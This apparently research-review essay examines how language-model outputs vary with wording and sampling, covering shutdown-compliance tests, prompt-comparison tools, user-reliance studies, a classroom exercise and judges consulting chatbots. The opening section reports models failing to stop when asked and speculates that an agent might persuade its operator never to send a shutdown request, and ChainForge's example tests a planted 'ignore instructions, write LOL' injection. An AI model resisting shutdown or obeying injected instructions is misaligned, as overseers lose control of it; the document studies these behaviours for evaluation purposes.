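The six requests differed in meaning as well as wording. A cancelled task gives the model no reason to continue, and this request produced the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three settings. A warning about the token budget may sound like a deadline, and one reply from Kimi K3 was "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Refusals are harder to excuse when the model has already confirmed that the request is genuine, as it had in 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat.

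Biyani and colleagues also ran the programming tasks without the signature system. In another test, they hid shutdown requests in files that the models read as part of their work, where stopping was the wrong response. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature system | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
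| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The last column suggests that Fable 5's rise from 0% to 23% came at least partly from suspicion of requests it could not verify, rather than unwillingness to shut down, and that this suspicion also protected it from the hidden requests. Gemini nearly always stopped when asked, but a stranger could stop it too. Removing the signature system also removed the instructions that named a trusted operator, so the comparison does not show which part of the system helped most.

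These tests cover only requests that have already arrived. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would appear perfectly compliant.

### Conditional dispositions

All dispositions depend on conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, and it remains fragile while wrapped in a blanket. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog wanted to eat it and would have if nobody had spoken. Similarly, o3's compliance with clear instructions does not show that it would comply without them.

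Sensitivity to wording can therefore refute a general claim without refuting a narrower one. The general claim "GPT-5 resists shutdown" is false, because one instruction reduced the rate to 0%. The narrower claim "GPT-5 resists a shutdown that would interrupt its task if nobody has told it which instruction takes priority" fits the same results. It is also useful, since developers often forget to specify the priority.

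An investigator can fit a list of conditions to any scatter of results after the fact. For example, someone could say that Llama 3.3 is disposed to break the law for companies named after mythical birds. To test that claim, an investigator would predict the violation rates for "Griffin Capital" and several other new names before running them. If the predictions failed, the investigator could defensibly say only that the violation rate varies widely with the name for no known reason.

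Like the earlier claim about emotional objections, a conditional claim needs to be tested with several wordings of each condition. If three vague instructions produce resistance in 78%, 85% and 90% of runs, and three clear ones in 1%, 2% and 4%, the difference is probably due to clarity rather than a particular phrase. If the clear instructions instead produced resistance in 1%, 40% and 85% of runs, clarity would not adequately explain the results. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues have this kind of evidence for loaded terms, which shifted outputs in the same direction across many topics and models.

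### Averages and worst cases

An average over wordings is the right summary for some questions. A newspaper that wants to know how often a model gives its readers left-leaning answers should average over the ways readers phrase their questions and give common phrasings more weight, so that one strange answer to an unusual wording has little effect on the result.

Safety assessments often need a summary other than the average. Suppose that an agent ignores a shutdown request in 0.1% of runs under each of 19 realistic wordings and in 20% under a twentieth. The average is about 1.1%. But a company usually writes its shutdown message once and uses it everywhere, so its agent would ignore either about 10 or about 2,000 of every 10,000 requests, depending on the wording. An attacker would also look for the worst wording, and a single failure may cause irreversible damage.

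Investigators looking for the worst case need to divide their runs differently. If 3,000 runs under one wording produce no failures, the failure rate under that wording is probably below 0.1%. If the 3,000 clean runs are spread evenly over 30 wordings, the same limit applies to the average rate, but the rate under any one wording could still be as high as 3% because each was run only 100 times. For a fixed number of runs, testing more wordings makes it easier to discover a serious weakness but harder to rule out a rare one under any given wording.

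The highest observed rate is also biased upwards. If the true failure rate is 5% under all of 36 wordings and each gets only ten runs, the chance that at least one will show a rate of 20% or more is 96%. A developer should therefore rerun the wordings that looked worst and estimate their rates from the new runs alone. The search should also stay within wordings that operators, users or attackers might plausibly write, since almost any model will fail on some string of text. If a plausible wording still has a high failure rate in the new runs, the developer should report that rate separately, because an average would hide the result that matters most to anyone who uses that wording.

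## Tools that show users many outputs, and studies of their effects

Developers who test a shutdown message can run it thousands of times and study the worst results, but a chat user normally sees one reply to a question. If a model would tell the tenant to negotiate in 60 of every 100 replies and to go to court in the other 40, the user sees one recommendation and no sign that another reply might give different advice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chat-based design can hide this randomness, which makes it hard for users to judge how far to trust a reply.

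Asking a model follow-up questions does not necessarily help users catch its errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and in nine of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer. Participants who did so had an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 of those who accepted a correct answer. Participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 attempts, but confidence rose in 19. One reason participants gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

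Contradictions in a model's answers can make people more careful. In one study, a participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. In a larger experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose prepared replies were wrong half the time. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, but they followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

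That last result comes from only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that ChatGPT had produced by itself, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the result. Each contradiction was also within a single reply, so the experiment does not show how people react to two replies that disagree.

### Varying the prompt and the model

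Early tools for comparing outputs were mainly for people who write prompts. *PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) describes one for users without training in language technology. The user picks a data set and a model, and the tool shows existing prompts as circles. A circle's height shows the prompt's accuracy on 20 test items, and similarly worded prompts sit close together. The user selects a prompt and asks whether changing a word or paraphrasing the whole sentence is likely to help more. PromptAid tries a sample of each kind of change and displays the average accuracy for each. The user then chooses one of the suggested rewordings, sees its score and tests it on other texts.

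In the published example, "What label best describes this news article?" scores 60%. Replacing "label" with "topic" raises the score to 70%, and a suggested paraphrase raises it to 80%. The example uses 20 items, so the rise from 60% to 80% is four more correct answers. A user who keeps trying prompts will probably find a high score by luck. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would score 85% or more on 20 items is about two thirds.

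In a study by Mishra and colleagues, ten computer science students tried to improve prompts with PromptAid and with a plain text box. They rated PromptAid as requiring less effort and were more confident in the final prompts they wrote with it. The study mainly compared these ratings rather than the prompts' accuracy on new texts, so the extra confidence may have been misplaced. The models, which included GPT-2, are now only of historical interest.

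*ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) lets users compare several models as well as several prompts. In the paper's example, a developer's writing assistant can expand, shorten or rewrite a passage. She worries that a passage might contain an instruction that the model follows, such as to ignore its other instructions and write "LOL". She enters the three commands and four test passages, selects four models and requests three replies to each combination. ChainForge sends all 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 requests. She can then read the replies side by side, add a rule that counts those beginning with "LOL", and plot the results by model. GPT-4 follows the planted instructions least often, but GPT-3.5 does nearly as well and is cheaper, so her team chooses GPT-3.5.

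In the laboratory study, 21 people first chose a model and a prompt for making emails more professional, then investigated a question of their own. Everyone saw the same replies and the same criteria, but participants interpreted and ranked the criteria very differently. About half only tried a few prompts and read the replies. The study did not compare ChainForge with another tool, so it shows that people could use ChainForge but not that it improved their decisions. Interviews with eight existing users revealed that people also used ChainForge to build systems for processing data, which Arawjo and colleagues had not expected.

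Later tools adapted the same idea to particular jobs. In *PromptHive* (Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024), ten mathematics experts wrote prompts that generate hints for algebra problems. An expert draws sample problems at random, writes several versions of a prompt and switches between their outputs with buttons. In a test with 358 learners, the hints were about as good as ones experts had written by hand. The experts' mental workload fell by more than half, and the job took hours instead of months. But the comparison was with writing every hint manually, so most of the improvement could come from having a model write the hints rather than from comparing prompts.

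### Reading fifty replies at once

Showing users more replies also gives them more to read. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues interviewed eight people who worked with language models, all of whom read outputs by hand. Some pasted replies into spreadsheets, and one company founder printed a thousand.

Their system, built on ChainForge, places complete replies in a grid. The user chooses what the rows and columns represent, for example one column per model, and then turns on a type of highlighting. One type colours long phrases that recur across replies, and another marks the five most distinctive words in each. A third gives the same colour to sentences from different replies that use similar words at a similar point in the text. The user can also split the replies into sentences and list the matching ones under one another,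 with repeated words in grey.

Gero and colleagues compared this system with a plain list that users could group by model or prompt. The 24 participants, all graduate students, did two kinds of task with each. In the first, they read nine versions of an email, chose one and edited it. The new system did not significantly change how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. In the second, they read 25 replies from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 and listed differences between the models. They found more differences with the new system and said it made the task easier.

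They also spent longer on the second task with the new system (9.7 minutes, compared with 8.8), and people who spent longer generally found more. The highlighting may therefore have helped partly by keeping them interested. The score counted the differences that participants listed, so it does not measure how many would reappear in another 50 replies.

The practical value was clearer when users brought their own work. One participant, who was preparing a prompt for a journalism application, had been reluctant to look at many replies but then discovered that the prompt failed once in 50, which would have broken her software. With only five replies, she would have had a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs 2% of the time. The highlighting worked less well on poems, which varied so much that the system found no matching sentences. A participant studying trademark disputes found that sentences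 lost their meaning when the system separated them from the rest of the reply.

### Paths that an agent did not take

Some newer tools let users compare the assumptions behind an answer instead of prompts or repeated replies. This matters because a model's replies may all rest on the same assumption. In the tenant's case, the assumption might be that staying on good terms with the landlord is unimportant. A user could then read a hundred replies that all recommend court and not learn that a tenant who needs a reference for the next flat should perhaps do something else.

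*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium trip. The agent finds a real price, but it applies only to state residents, and some of the pupils live out of state. The teacher could check every step the agent took without noticing the problem. After the agent finishes, an Agentic Path Map shows which choices the agent made and what other reasonable choices would have produced.

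The researchers tested such a map on data analysis. Each column is one complete analysis, and the columns run from the lowest result to the highest. The rows list choices, such as which other variables to take into account, and filled boxes show which choices each analysis made. Clicking a box shows the reason for that choice, and the code appears at the bottom.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. They considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects a capuchin monkey group's chances of winning a fight. For each question, they first marked the most likely relationship on a scale and adjusted a band to show how uncertain they were. They then saw results from an AI agent and marked the scale again. For one question, they saw a single analysis, the one with the lowest or highest of nine results.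 For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or three of them (the lowest, median and highest).

The main measure was the weight participants gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief)

A participant who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. When participants see several analyses, the formula uses the extreme that they moved towards. The table gives the estimated differences, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

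| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine analyses compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Width of the uncertainty band, as a share of the scale | +0.02 (−0.02 to 0.05) | +0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| Time spent on the results, in seconds | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
| Effort due to the complexity of the material, on a scale of 1 to 9 | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
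| Effort due to the presentation | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Useful effort, of the kind that goes with learning | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

Seeing several analyses clearly reduced the influence of an extreme one. In the example above, the participant would end at about 3 instead of 6. But the study deliberately always used a misleading analysis as the single one. An agent that picked one of the nine at random would pick the lowest or highest only 22% of the time. If it picked the median, that single result would have moved people towards the middle just as well, with less to read.

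The second row of the table is less encouraging because the uncertainty bands hardly widened, even though the results ranged from negative to positive, which should make a reader much less sure of the answer. Seven participants said they became more uncertain, five settled on the median, and four looked for the one correct analysis. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accept that a set of analyses like this has no single correct conclusion, so moving towards the median is not necessarily an improvement.

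They also report diminishing returns from showing nine analyses instead of three. This is plausible, but the intervals in the last column are too wide to establish it. The data are still consistent with nine analyses reducing the weight on extreme results by a further 0.25, which is almost as large as the main effect.

The strongest argument for showing alternatives may be that people rarely think of them. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or variable. About two thirds preferred the display with several analyses. However, human experts had prepared the choices, and an agent that finds its own may include bad ones or miss an important one. The study also did not measure how much money it costs to compute the alternatives.

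### Choices behind an open-ended answer

Responses to questions without a correct answer also depend on hidden choices. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that displays these choices for questions such as "Should we fear death?" The user first chooses how to approach the question, perhaps by asking whether death deprives us of something valuable or by starting from the experience of facing it. Each choice leads to another question, such as what exactly is lost, until the user reaches an answer. A tree shows where the user is and which branches are unexplored. The user can also start with an answer and trace it back to the choices behind it, or see where the paths to two answers separate.

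AI agents write these trees in advance, then check and repair them. One check is for missing reasonable options, and another is for options that commit the user to more than is written in them. A philosopher, an alignment researcher and a poet helped adapt the system to their fields. Its checks matched the experts' verdicts on 91% of test cases that had not been used in the adaptation. The trees contain an average of 140 answers for a philosophical question and 632 for a poem.

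Fifteen students tried the system, five in each field. The philosophy students developed a position with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay. They then explored the tree for up to 20 minutes and revised it. All five made changes:

- One reversed the answer, deciding that being identical is no different from being indistinguishable.
- Two kept their answer but changed a definition or conclusion.
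- One separated several meanings of the question before answering it.
- One added open questions at the end.

The five alignment students decided how an AI assistant should respond to a difficult request. They began by ranking four sample replies and later judged paths through a tree. One student worked on a request for a blog post about treating cancer with cow urine and found a doubtful assumption that explained a group of bad replies. The student then added three points to the assistant's instructions, including that it should refer the user to a doctor. Two of the five students changed their ideal reply or added a second one. Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident."

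Four of the five poetry students said they had learned something about poetry from the tree, while none had learned anything from ChatGPT. The fifth felt "cluttered" by too many lines. Two wondered whether a poem built from the system's ideas would still be their own. Some philosophy students were also uncomfortable with the amount of material, and one worried about losing sight of the original question.

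These revisions are weaker evidence than they appear, because everyone used the ordinary method first and the new system second. Another 20 minutes with ChatGPT, or a second look at the essay, might also have led to changes. The alignment students spent about ten minutes on the ranking and 35 on the tree. Ye and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts and had no one else judge whether the revised work was better. The study is good evidence that users found considerations they had missed, and the reversed essay shows that this can matter. It cannot show how much of the benefit came from the display.

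### Trust and better decisions

Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for measuring decisions, because a tool can make people more suspicious of a model without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links a model's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. Participants said they trusted the model less, but how much they relied on it and how confident they were did not change significantly. Learning the new interface may have left them less time for editing.

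Kim and colleagues measured decisions by recording how often people followed answers known to be right or wrong. Their results favour a different kind of help, links to sources, which made participants in the experiment with the fictional model Theta more likely to follow correct answers and less likely to follow incorrect ones. In the smaller study with ChatGPT, participants overcame a wrong answer 11 times, seven of them after checking a source. Participants sometimes kept a wrong answer even after checking sources, but a source can contain information that more replies from the same model do not.

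This matters most when all the replies agree. Agreement can be very weak evidence of truth, as the birth dates that Falcon consistently repeated showed, yet people in the ChatGPT study became more confident when they saw the same answer again. A grid that highlights identical sentences could make a shared error look even more convincing. The experiment on Agentic Path Maps did not test this. It used only data sets whose results ranged from negative to positive, so no participant saw several analyses that agreed. A test of decision quality should include questions on which every displayed reply is wrong.

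### Choosing the answer one likes

When replies disagree, a user may pick the one they like most. This is often the purpose of generating several versions of an email or a poem, but for a factual question or a statistical analysis, it can make a wrong answer seem better supported. If a model gives a particular wrong answer in 20% of its replies, a user who reads ten replies has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. A user who hopes that answer is true will therefore usually find a well-written argument for it.

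One participant in the study of Agentic Path Maps reported choosing the analysis that best matched their beliefs, and two others raised the danger of p-hacking. More participants may have chosen this way without noticing it or wanting to admit it. The tenant might do the same, reading three replies in favour of negotiation and two in favour of court, but remembering only those in favour of court.

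The display could make such choices harder. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that some interfaces show the available choices first and hide their outcomes until the user acts. An analyst would then have to decide which variables to include before seeing the result. The philosophy tool lets users browse the answers first and work backwards to the assumptions. This helps them understand a position they already find attractive, but it also makes it easy to adopt whatever assumptions lead to it.

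## Perturbation in classrooms, humanities research and courts

Anyone can compare a model's outputs without special software by asking the same question again. Teachers, an archaeologist and a judge have done this to find out what kind of thing a model's answer is. They saw similar behaviour but explained it in very different ways.

### A classroom exercise

Jacomy and Borra turned their birth-date experiment into an exercise for students. The class chooses a little-known person who has a Wikipedia page, since the birth dates models give vary most for such people. Students ask a chatbot when the person was born, repeat the question several times in the same words and in different words, and then ask whether it is certain.

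Jacomy and Borra's example is Jon Micah Sumrall, the singer of the rock band Kutless, who was born on October 13, 1980, according to Wikipedia. In 2024 ChatGPT stated as fact that he was born on October 25, 1977. Other replies gave December 28, 1977, December 26, 1978, December 26, 1979 and May 24, 1980. All five dates fall within three years of the right one, so the model had approximate information, but it never presented the date as approximate. When Jacomy and Borra asked whether it knew the date with certainty, some replies were yes with a date, some were no, and most suggested that it did not know but gave a date anyway.

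A chatbot normally samples at a higher temperature than the original experiment used, so two dates can differ even if the change in wording had no effect. Students who want to know whether "exact" and "precise" produce different dates would have to ask each version of the question several times. This hardly matters for the main lesson, because a handful of replies would rarely contain five different dates if the model gave one date most of the probability. A teacher should also switch off web search, because otherwise the exercise will mostly test the search engine.

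Jacomy and Borra call everyday use of chatbots "docile" because the user wants a result, takes the reply and moves on. Indocile use deliberately challenges the machine. They compare it to sociologists' breaching experiments, which break an unspoken social rule to make people notice it. They also describe the exercise as "critical technical practice", a term from Philip Agre, a former AI researcher who proposed in 1997 to combine the craft of designing technology with critical reflection on the ideas built into it. By changing prompts, the students test their own assumption that a chatbot knows things as a person does, although they don't design a model themselves.

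According to Jacomy and Borra, this corrects students' beliefs better than reading criticism does. The criticism they have in mind is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without reference to meaning. That description contradicts the experience of students who have watched ChatGPT succeed at difficult tasks, and they can only accept it on authority, whereas they have seen the five birth dates for one singer themselves.

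The argument is plausible, but Jacomy and Borra report no test of it. They did not measure students' beliefs before and after the exercise, or compare these students with others who had read the criticism. An experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some indirect support, since people followed wrong answers less often if the explanation contradicted itself. In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign classes to the exercise or the reading, then observe how the students use a chatbot some weeks later.

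Such a test should also check whether students still accept correct answers, because the exercise uses hand-picked failures. Jacomy and Borra suggest ten names for which GPT-4 always gave a date but was least consistent. A student who tried only those names might conclude that chatbots can't give anyone's birth date correctly, although GPT-4 gave Steve Jobs's correctly under all 32 wordings. Adding one famous person to the exercise would help prevent this.

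### Behaviour spaces

Shawn Graham spent years building agent-based models from archaeological data, and in 2024 he proposed studying language models the same way. In an agent-based model, software agents interact in a simulated environment. A simulation of trade between ancient villages, for instance, might have one setting for how far people travel and another for how often they exchange pots. The modeller runs the simulation hundreds of times at each combination of settings, because the same conditions could have led to outcomes other than the one that happened. The range of possible outcomes is called the behaviour space, and the archaeologist looks for the combinations of settings that best match the real finds.

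Graham's version sends one prompt to a language model many times at each combination of temperature and top-p. His example asked Cohere's Command-R for a haiku about the American politician Bob Dole. Twenty haiku at each combination of five temperatures and five top-p values would give 500. He also imagined a library of standard prompts for comparing models. He later reported a fault in the code that generated the variations, so his plots illustrate the proposal but are not reliable measurements of Command-R.

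To map the landscape, Graham calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of replies. If *a* and *b* are lists of how often each word occurs in two replies, the similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Scores range from 0, for replies with no words in common, to 1, for replies with the same words in the same proportions. Replies that give opposite advice can still score high. "You should negotiate" and "You should not negotiate" share three words, so they score 3 / (√3 × √4), or 0.87. Giving rare words more weight, as Graham planned to do, changes the score, but the method still compares words rather than recommendations.

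The analogy with simulation holds for randomness. A single run is weak evidence about either kind of system, and settings can interact, so it makes sense to repeat the run at every combination of settings. But the settings of an archaeological simulation represent something in the past. If only short journeys reproduce the real distribution of pots, and the simulation's rules are realistic, the archaeologist has learned something about past travel. Temperature and top-p don't represent anything in Bob Dole's life, and there is no record to compare the haiku with, so the landscape describes only the model.

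This limit matters more when the prompt is about history. A historian who asked a model 1,000 times how an election might have gone would learn which stories the model tends to write. Those stories might leave out outcomes that were possible and often include one that was impossible. The analogy would work better if the investigator varied something with a real-world counterpart, such as the age of a simulated survey respondent, and compared the replies with a real survey.

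### Thirty answers in *United States v. Deleon*

American judges often interpret a law or contract by its ordinary meaning, which is roughly what its words would convey to an ordinary speaker. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". His court, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, later decided *United States v. Deleon* (2024). The defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the sentencing guidelines prescribe a heavier penalty if a robber "physically restrained" a victim.

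Newsom wrote a separate opinion about the phrase. He asked ChatGPT and then Claude for its ordinary meaning, and when he asked Claude again, he received a slightly different answer. This worried him because a printed dictionary does not change its definitions within seconds. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time, and printed all 30 replies in an appendix. Their length and examples varied, but he found a "common core": physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or a device.

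Newsom came to see the variation as a virtue. He argued that if you asked people in the street what "physically restrained" means, no two would use exactly the same words, but their answers would share a common core, which is the ordinary meaning. He also noted that chatbots vary their wording by design. He acknowledged the limits of his experiment and recommended using models to supplement dictionaries, not replace them.

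Newsom voted to uphold the heavier sentence because the court's earlier decisions, which he thought were wrong, allowed threatening someone with a gun to count as physical restraint. The models' replies did not decide the case. Their definitions supported the reading he already favoured, which another judge had reached with dictionaries.

Some variation that looks marginal could matter in another case. The first of Claude's ten replies lists "blocking their path" as an example of restraint, while none of ChatGPT's ten mentions it. Another opinion in *Deleon* describes a robbery in which the defendants pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's path. A different appeals court upheld the heavier penalty in that case. A lawyer in a case like that would care which reply the judge had read. Newsom also asked the models only for a definition, not whether pointing a gun at a cashier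 restrains the cashier, which was the disputed point.

### Are repeated answers like a survey?

Corpus linguists study meaning by searching large collections of real text to see how people use a word. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, two critics who favour this method, put the trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that 68 replies amounted to yes, 18 said it was not landscaping in the traditional sense, and 14 said it could be under certain conditions. Lee and Egbert argue that these replies are "the opinion of the one" and not "data from the many", because they all come from one model.

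They go too far when they treat inconsistency itself as proof that the answers are not empirical, since surveys of different people also give different results. Their better objection is that nobody has shown that repeated replies represent the public. The shares also depend on the temperature setting. If ChatGPT chose between "yes" and everything else in a single token, a share of 68% at a temperature of 1 would become 82% at 0.5 and 59% at 2. The share of English speakers who would call the job landscaping does not depend on temperature, so an investigator would have to compare the model with a real survey before interpreting its percentages.

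Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, made such a comparison. They used 138 short insurance disputes that about 1,300 people had already judged, with roughly 30 judgments each. For 15 models, they took the probability of "covered" minus the probability of "not covered", which gives a number Δ between −1 and 1. If a model's uncertainty matched the division of opinion among people, the result would be

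share of people answering "covered" = 0.5 + 0.5Δ

GPT-4 with a plain yes-or-no question came closest to the human answers, explaining 60% of their variance. But its answers were far more extreme than the public's. As GPT-4 went from certain refusal to certain coverage, the share of people who thought the damage was covered rose by only about 52 percentage points, where a perfect match would give 100 (a slope of 0.26 instead of 0.5). In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint, and the policy covers a flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the damage was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

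Purushothama and colleagues also asked each question in nine forms. All nine forms produced the same judgment in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some forms are confusing, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, and the study does not show how consistently people would answer them. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least seven forms in 125 of the 138 disputes. The other models were mostly small, the oldest was GPT-2, and none reasoned before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the models a judge would use today.

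Smaller changes to a question can also reverse an answer. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked a small Mistral model Newsom's trampoline question, and it answered that the job can be landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that it typically is not. They regard the addition as neutral, but it invites the model to find another name, much like a leading survey question. They took only one reply per prompt and present the result as a demonstration, not an estimate of how often this happens. It still shows that a judge could easily influence an answer without intending to.

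### The legal debate since *Deleon*

Judges other than Newsom have also consulted language models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an animal-cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked a model whether leaving a dog in a parked car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. Deahl wanted to test a claim about common knowledge. Repeated replies from a model cannot replace a survey of what people believe about hot cars, or a vet's judgment of whether those beliefs are right.

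Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) argues that practical problems make widespread adoption undesirable for now, but it assumes that the practice will become more common and recommends ways to do it well. Critics disagree about whether better experiments would solve the problem. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) re-examined several published attempts at interpretation with language models and found that small changes to the model, settings or input could change the outcome. They call this a reliability gap. Closing it would still leave an "epistemic gap", because a repeatable method may measure the wrong thing. They compare this to surveying breakfast cereal buyers to find out how hot the sun is. In *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object that private interests shape the models. If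 a developer's choices biased every reply in the same direction, the replies would still have a clear common core.

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that a model could accurately predict ordinary people's answers. It still rejects the method, because deciding whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers an ambulance involves a judgment about what the law should do, and a poll gives nobody the authority to make that judgment. If this argument is right, there is no reason to repeat the query to test whether the answers are stable.

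Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers with court decisions on whether a legal text was ambiguous. The model disagreed with the court in four of eight cases. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, and judges differ over how clear a text must be. Scher's procedural objection is stronger. A judge who consults a chatbot privately may breach the rules on ex parte communication, which restrict discussion of a case in the parties' absence. The parties would also have no chance to show that rewording the prompt produces the opposite answer. Waldon and colleagues similarly want opposing parties to have access to the same model and the exact prompts and settings.

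They propose using models to find arguments that a judge may have overlooked. Variation then becomes useful, because the judge assesses each argument on its merits, whether it appeared in one reply or ninety.

### Three readings of the same variation

Suppose 68 of 100 replies agree and the other 32 differ. If the question was when a singer was born, at least 32 replies are wrong, and Jacomy and Borra would call this ignorance. If the request was for a haiku, none of the replies is wrong, and Graham would see a range of possibilities. If the question was what a phrase means, Newsom might see the variation as ordinary speakers putting the same idea in different words, while Lee and Egbert would see a single source giving inconsistent answers.

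The same sampling process can produce all these patterns, so the percentages alone are not enough to tell which reading is right. A public record can settle the birth date, and a survey can show whether speakers disagree about a word. More than one reading can also be right. For example, speakers may disagree about "landscaping" while the model's outputs overstate or understate how much they disagree.

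The kind of variation matters too. Newsom mostly saw differences in phrasing, whereas Lee and Egbert counted different verdicts. Newsom identified the common core himself, after forming a view of the phrase. It would be safer to have someone who doesn't know the judge's view sort the replies into categories chosen in advance.

### What case reports can establish

A case report can show that something is possible. ChatGPT's five dates for Sumrall refute the idea that it looks up birth dates in a fixed record, and in *Deleon* a judge noticed variation, investigated it and published the results. Such reports can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test, such as Newsom's comparison with everyday speech.

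These examples cannot show how often a problem occurs, because people choose striking ones. Jacomy and Borra selected names that produced inconsistent dates, and Waldon and colleagues adjusted their prompts until the answers changed. Newsom disclosed his queries, but if a judge consults a chatbot without mentioning it, no one can report the case. A single case also cannot show that varying prompts improves a decision. Newsom might have reached the same reading of "physically restrained" without any of the 30 replies, and his vote followed precedent anyway.

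Publishing the raw material makes a case much more useful. Because Newsom printed every reply, a reader can search them for "blocking their path" and disagree with him about which differences are marginal. But the free chat services have changed since August 2024, so nobody can now ask the versions from that time whether pointing a gun at a cashier counts as physically restraining them.
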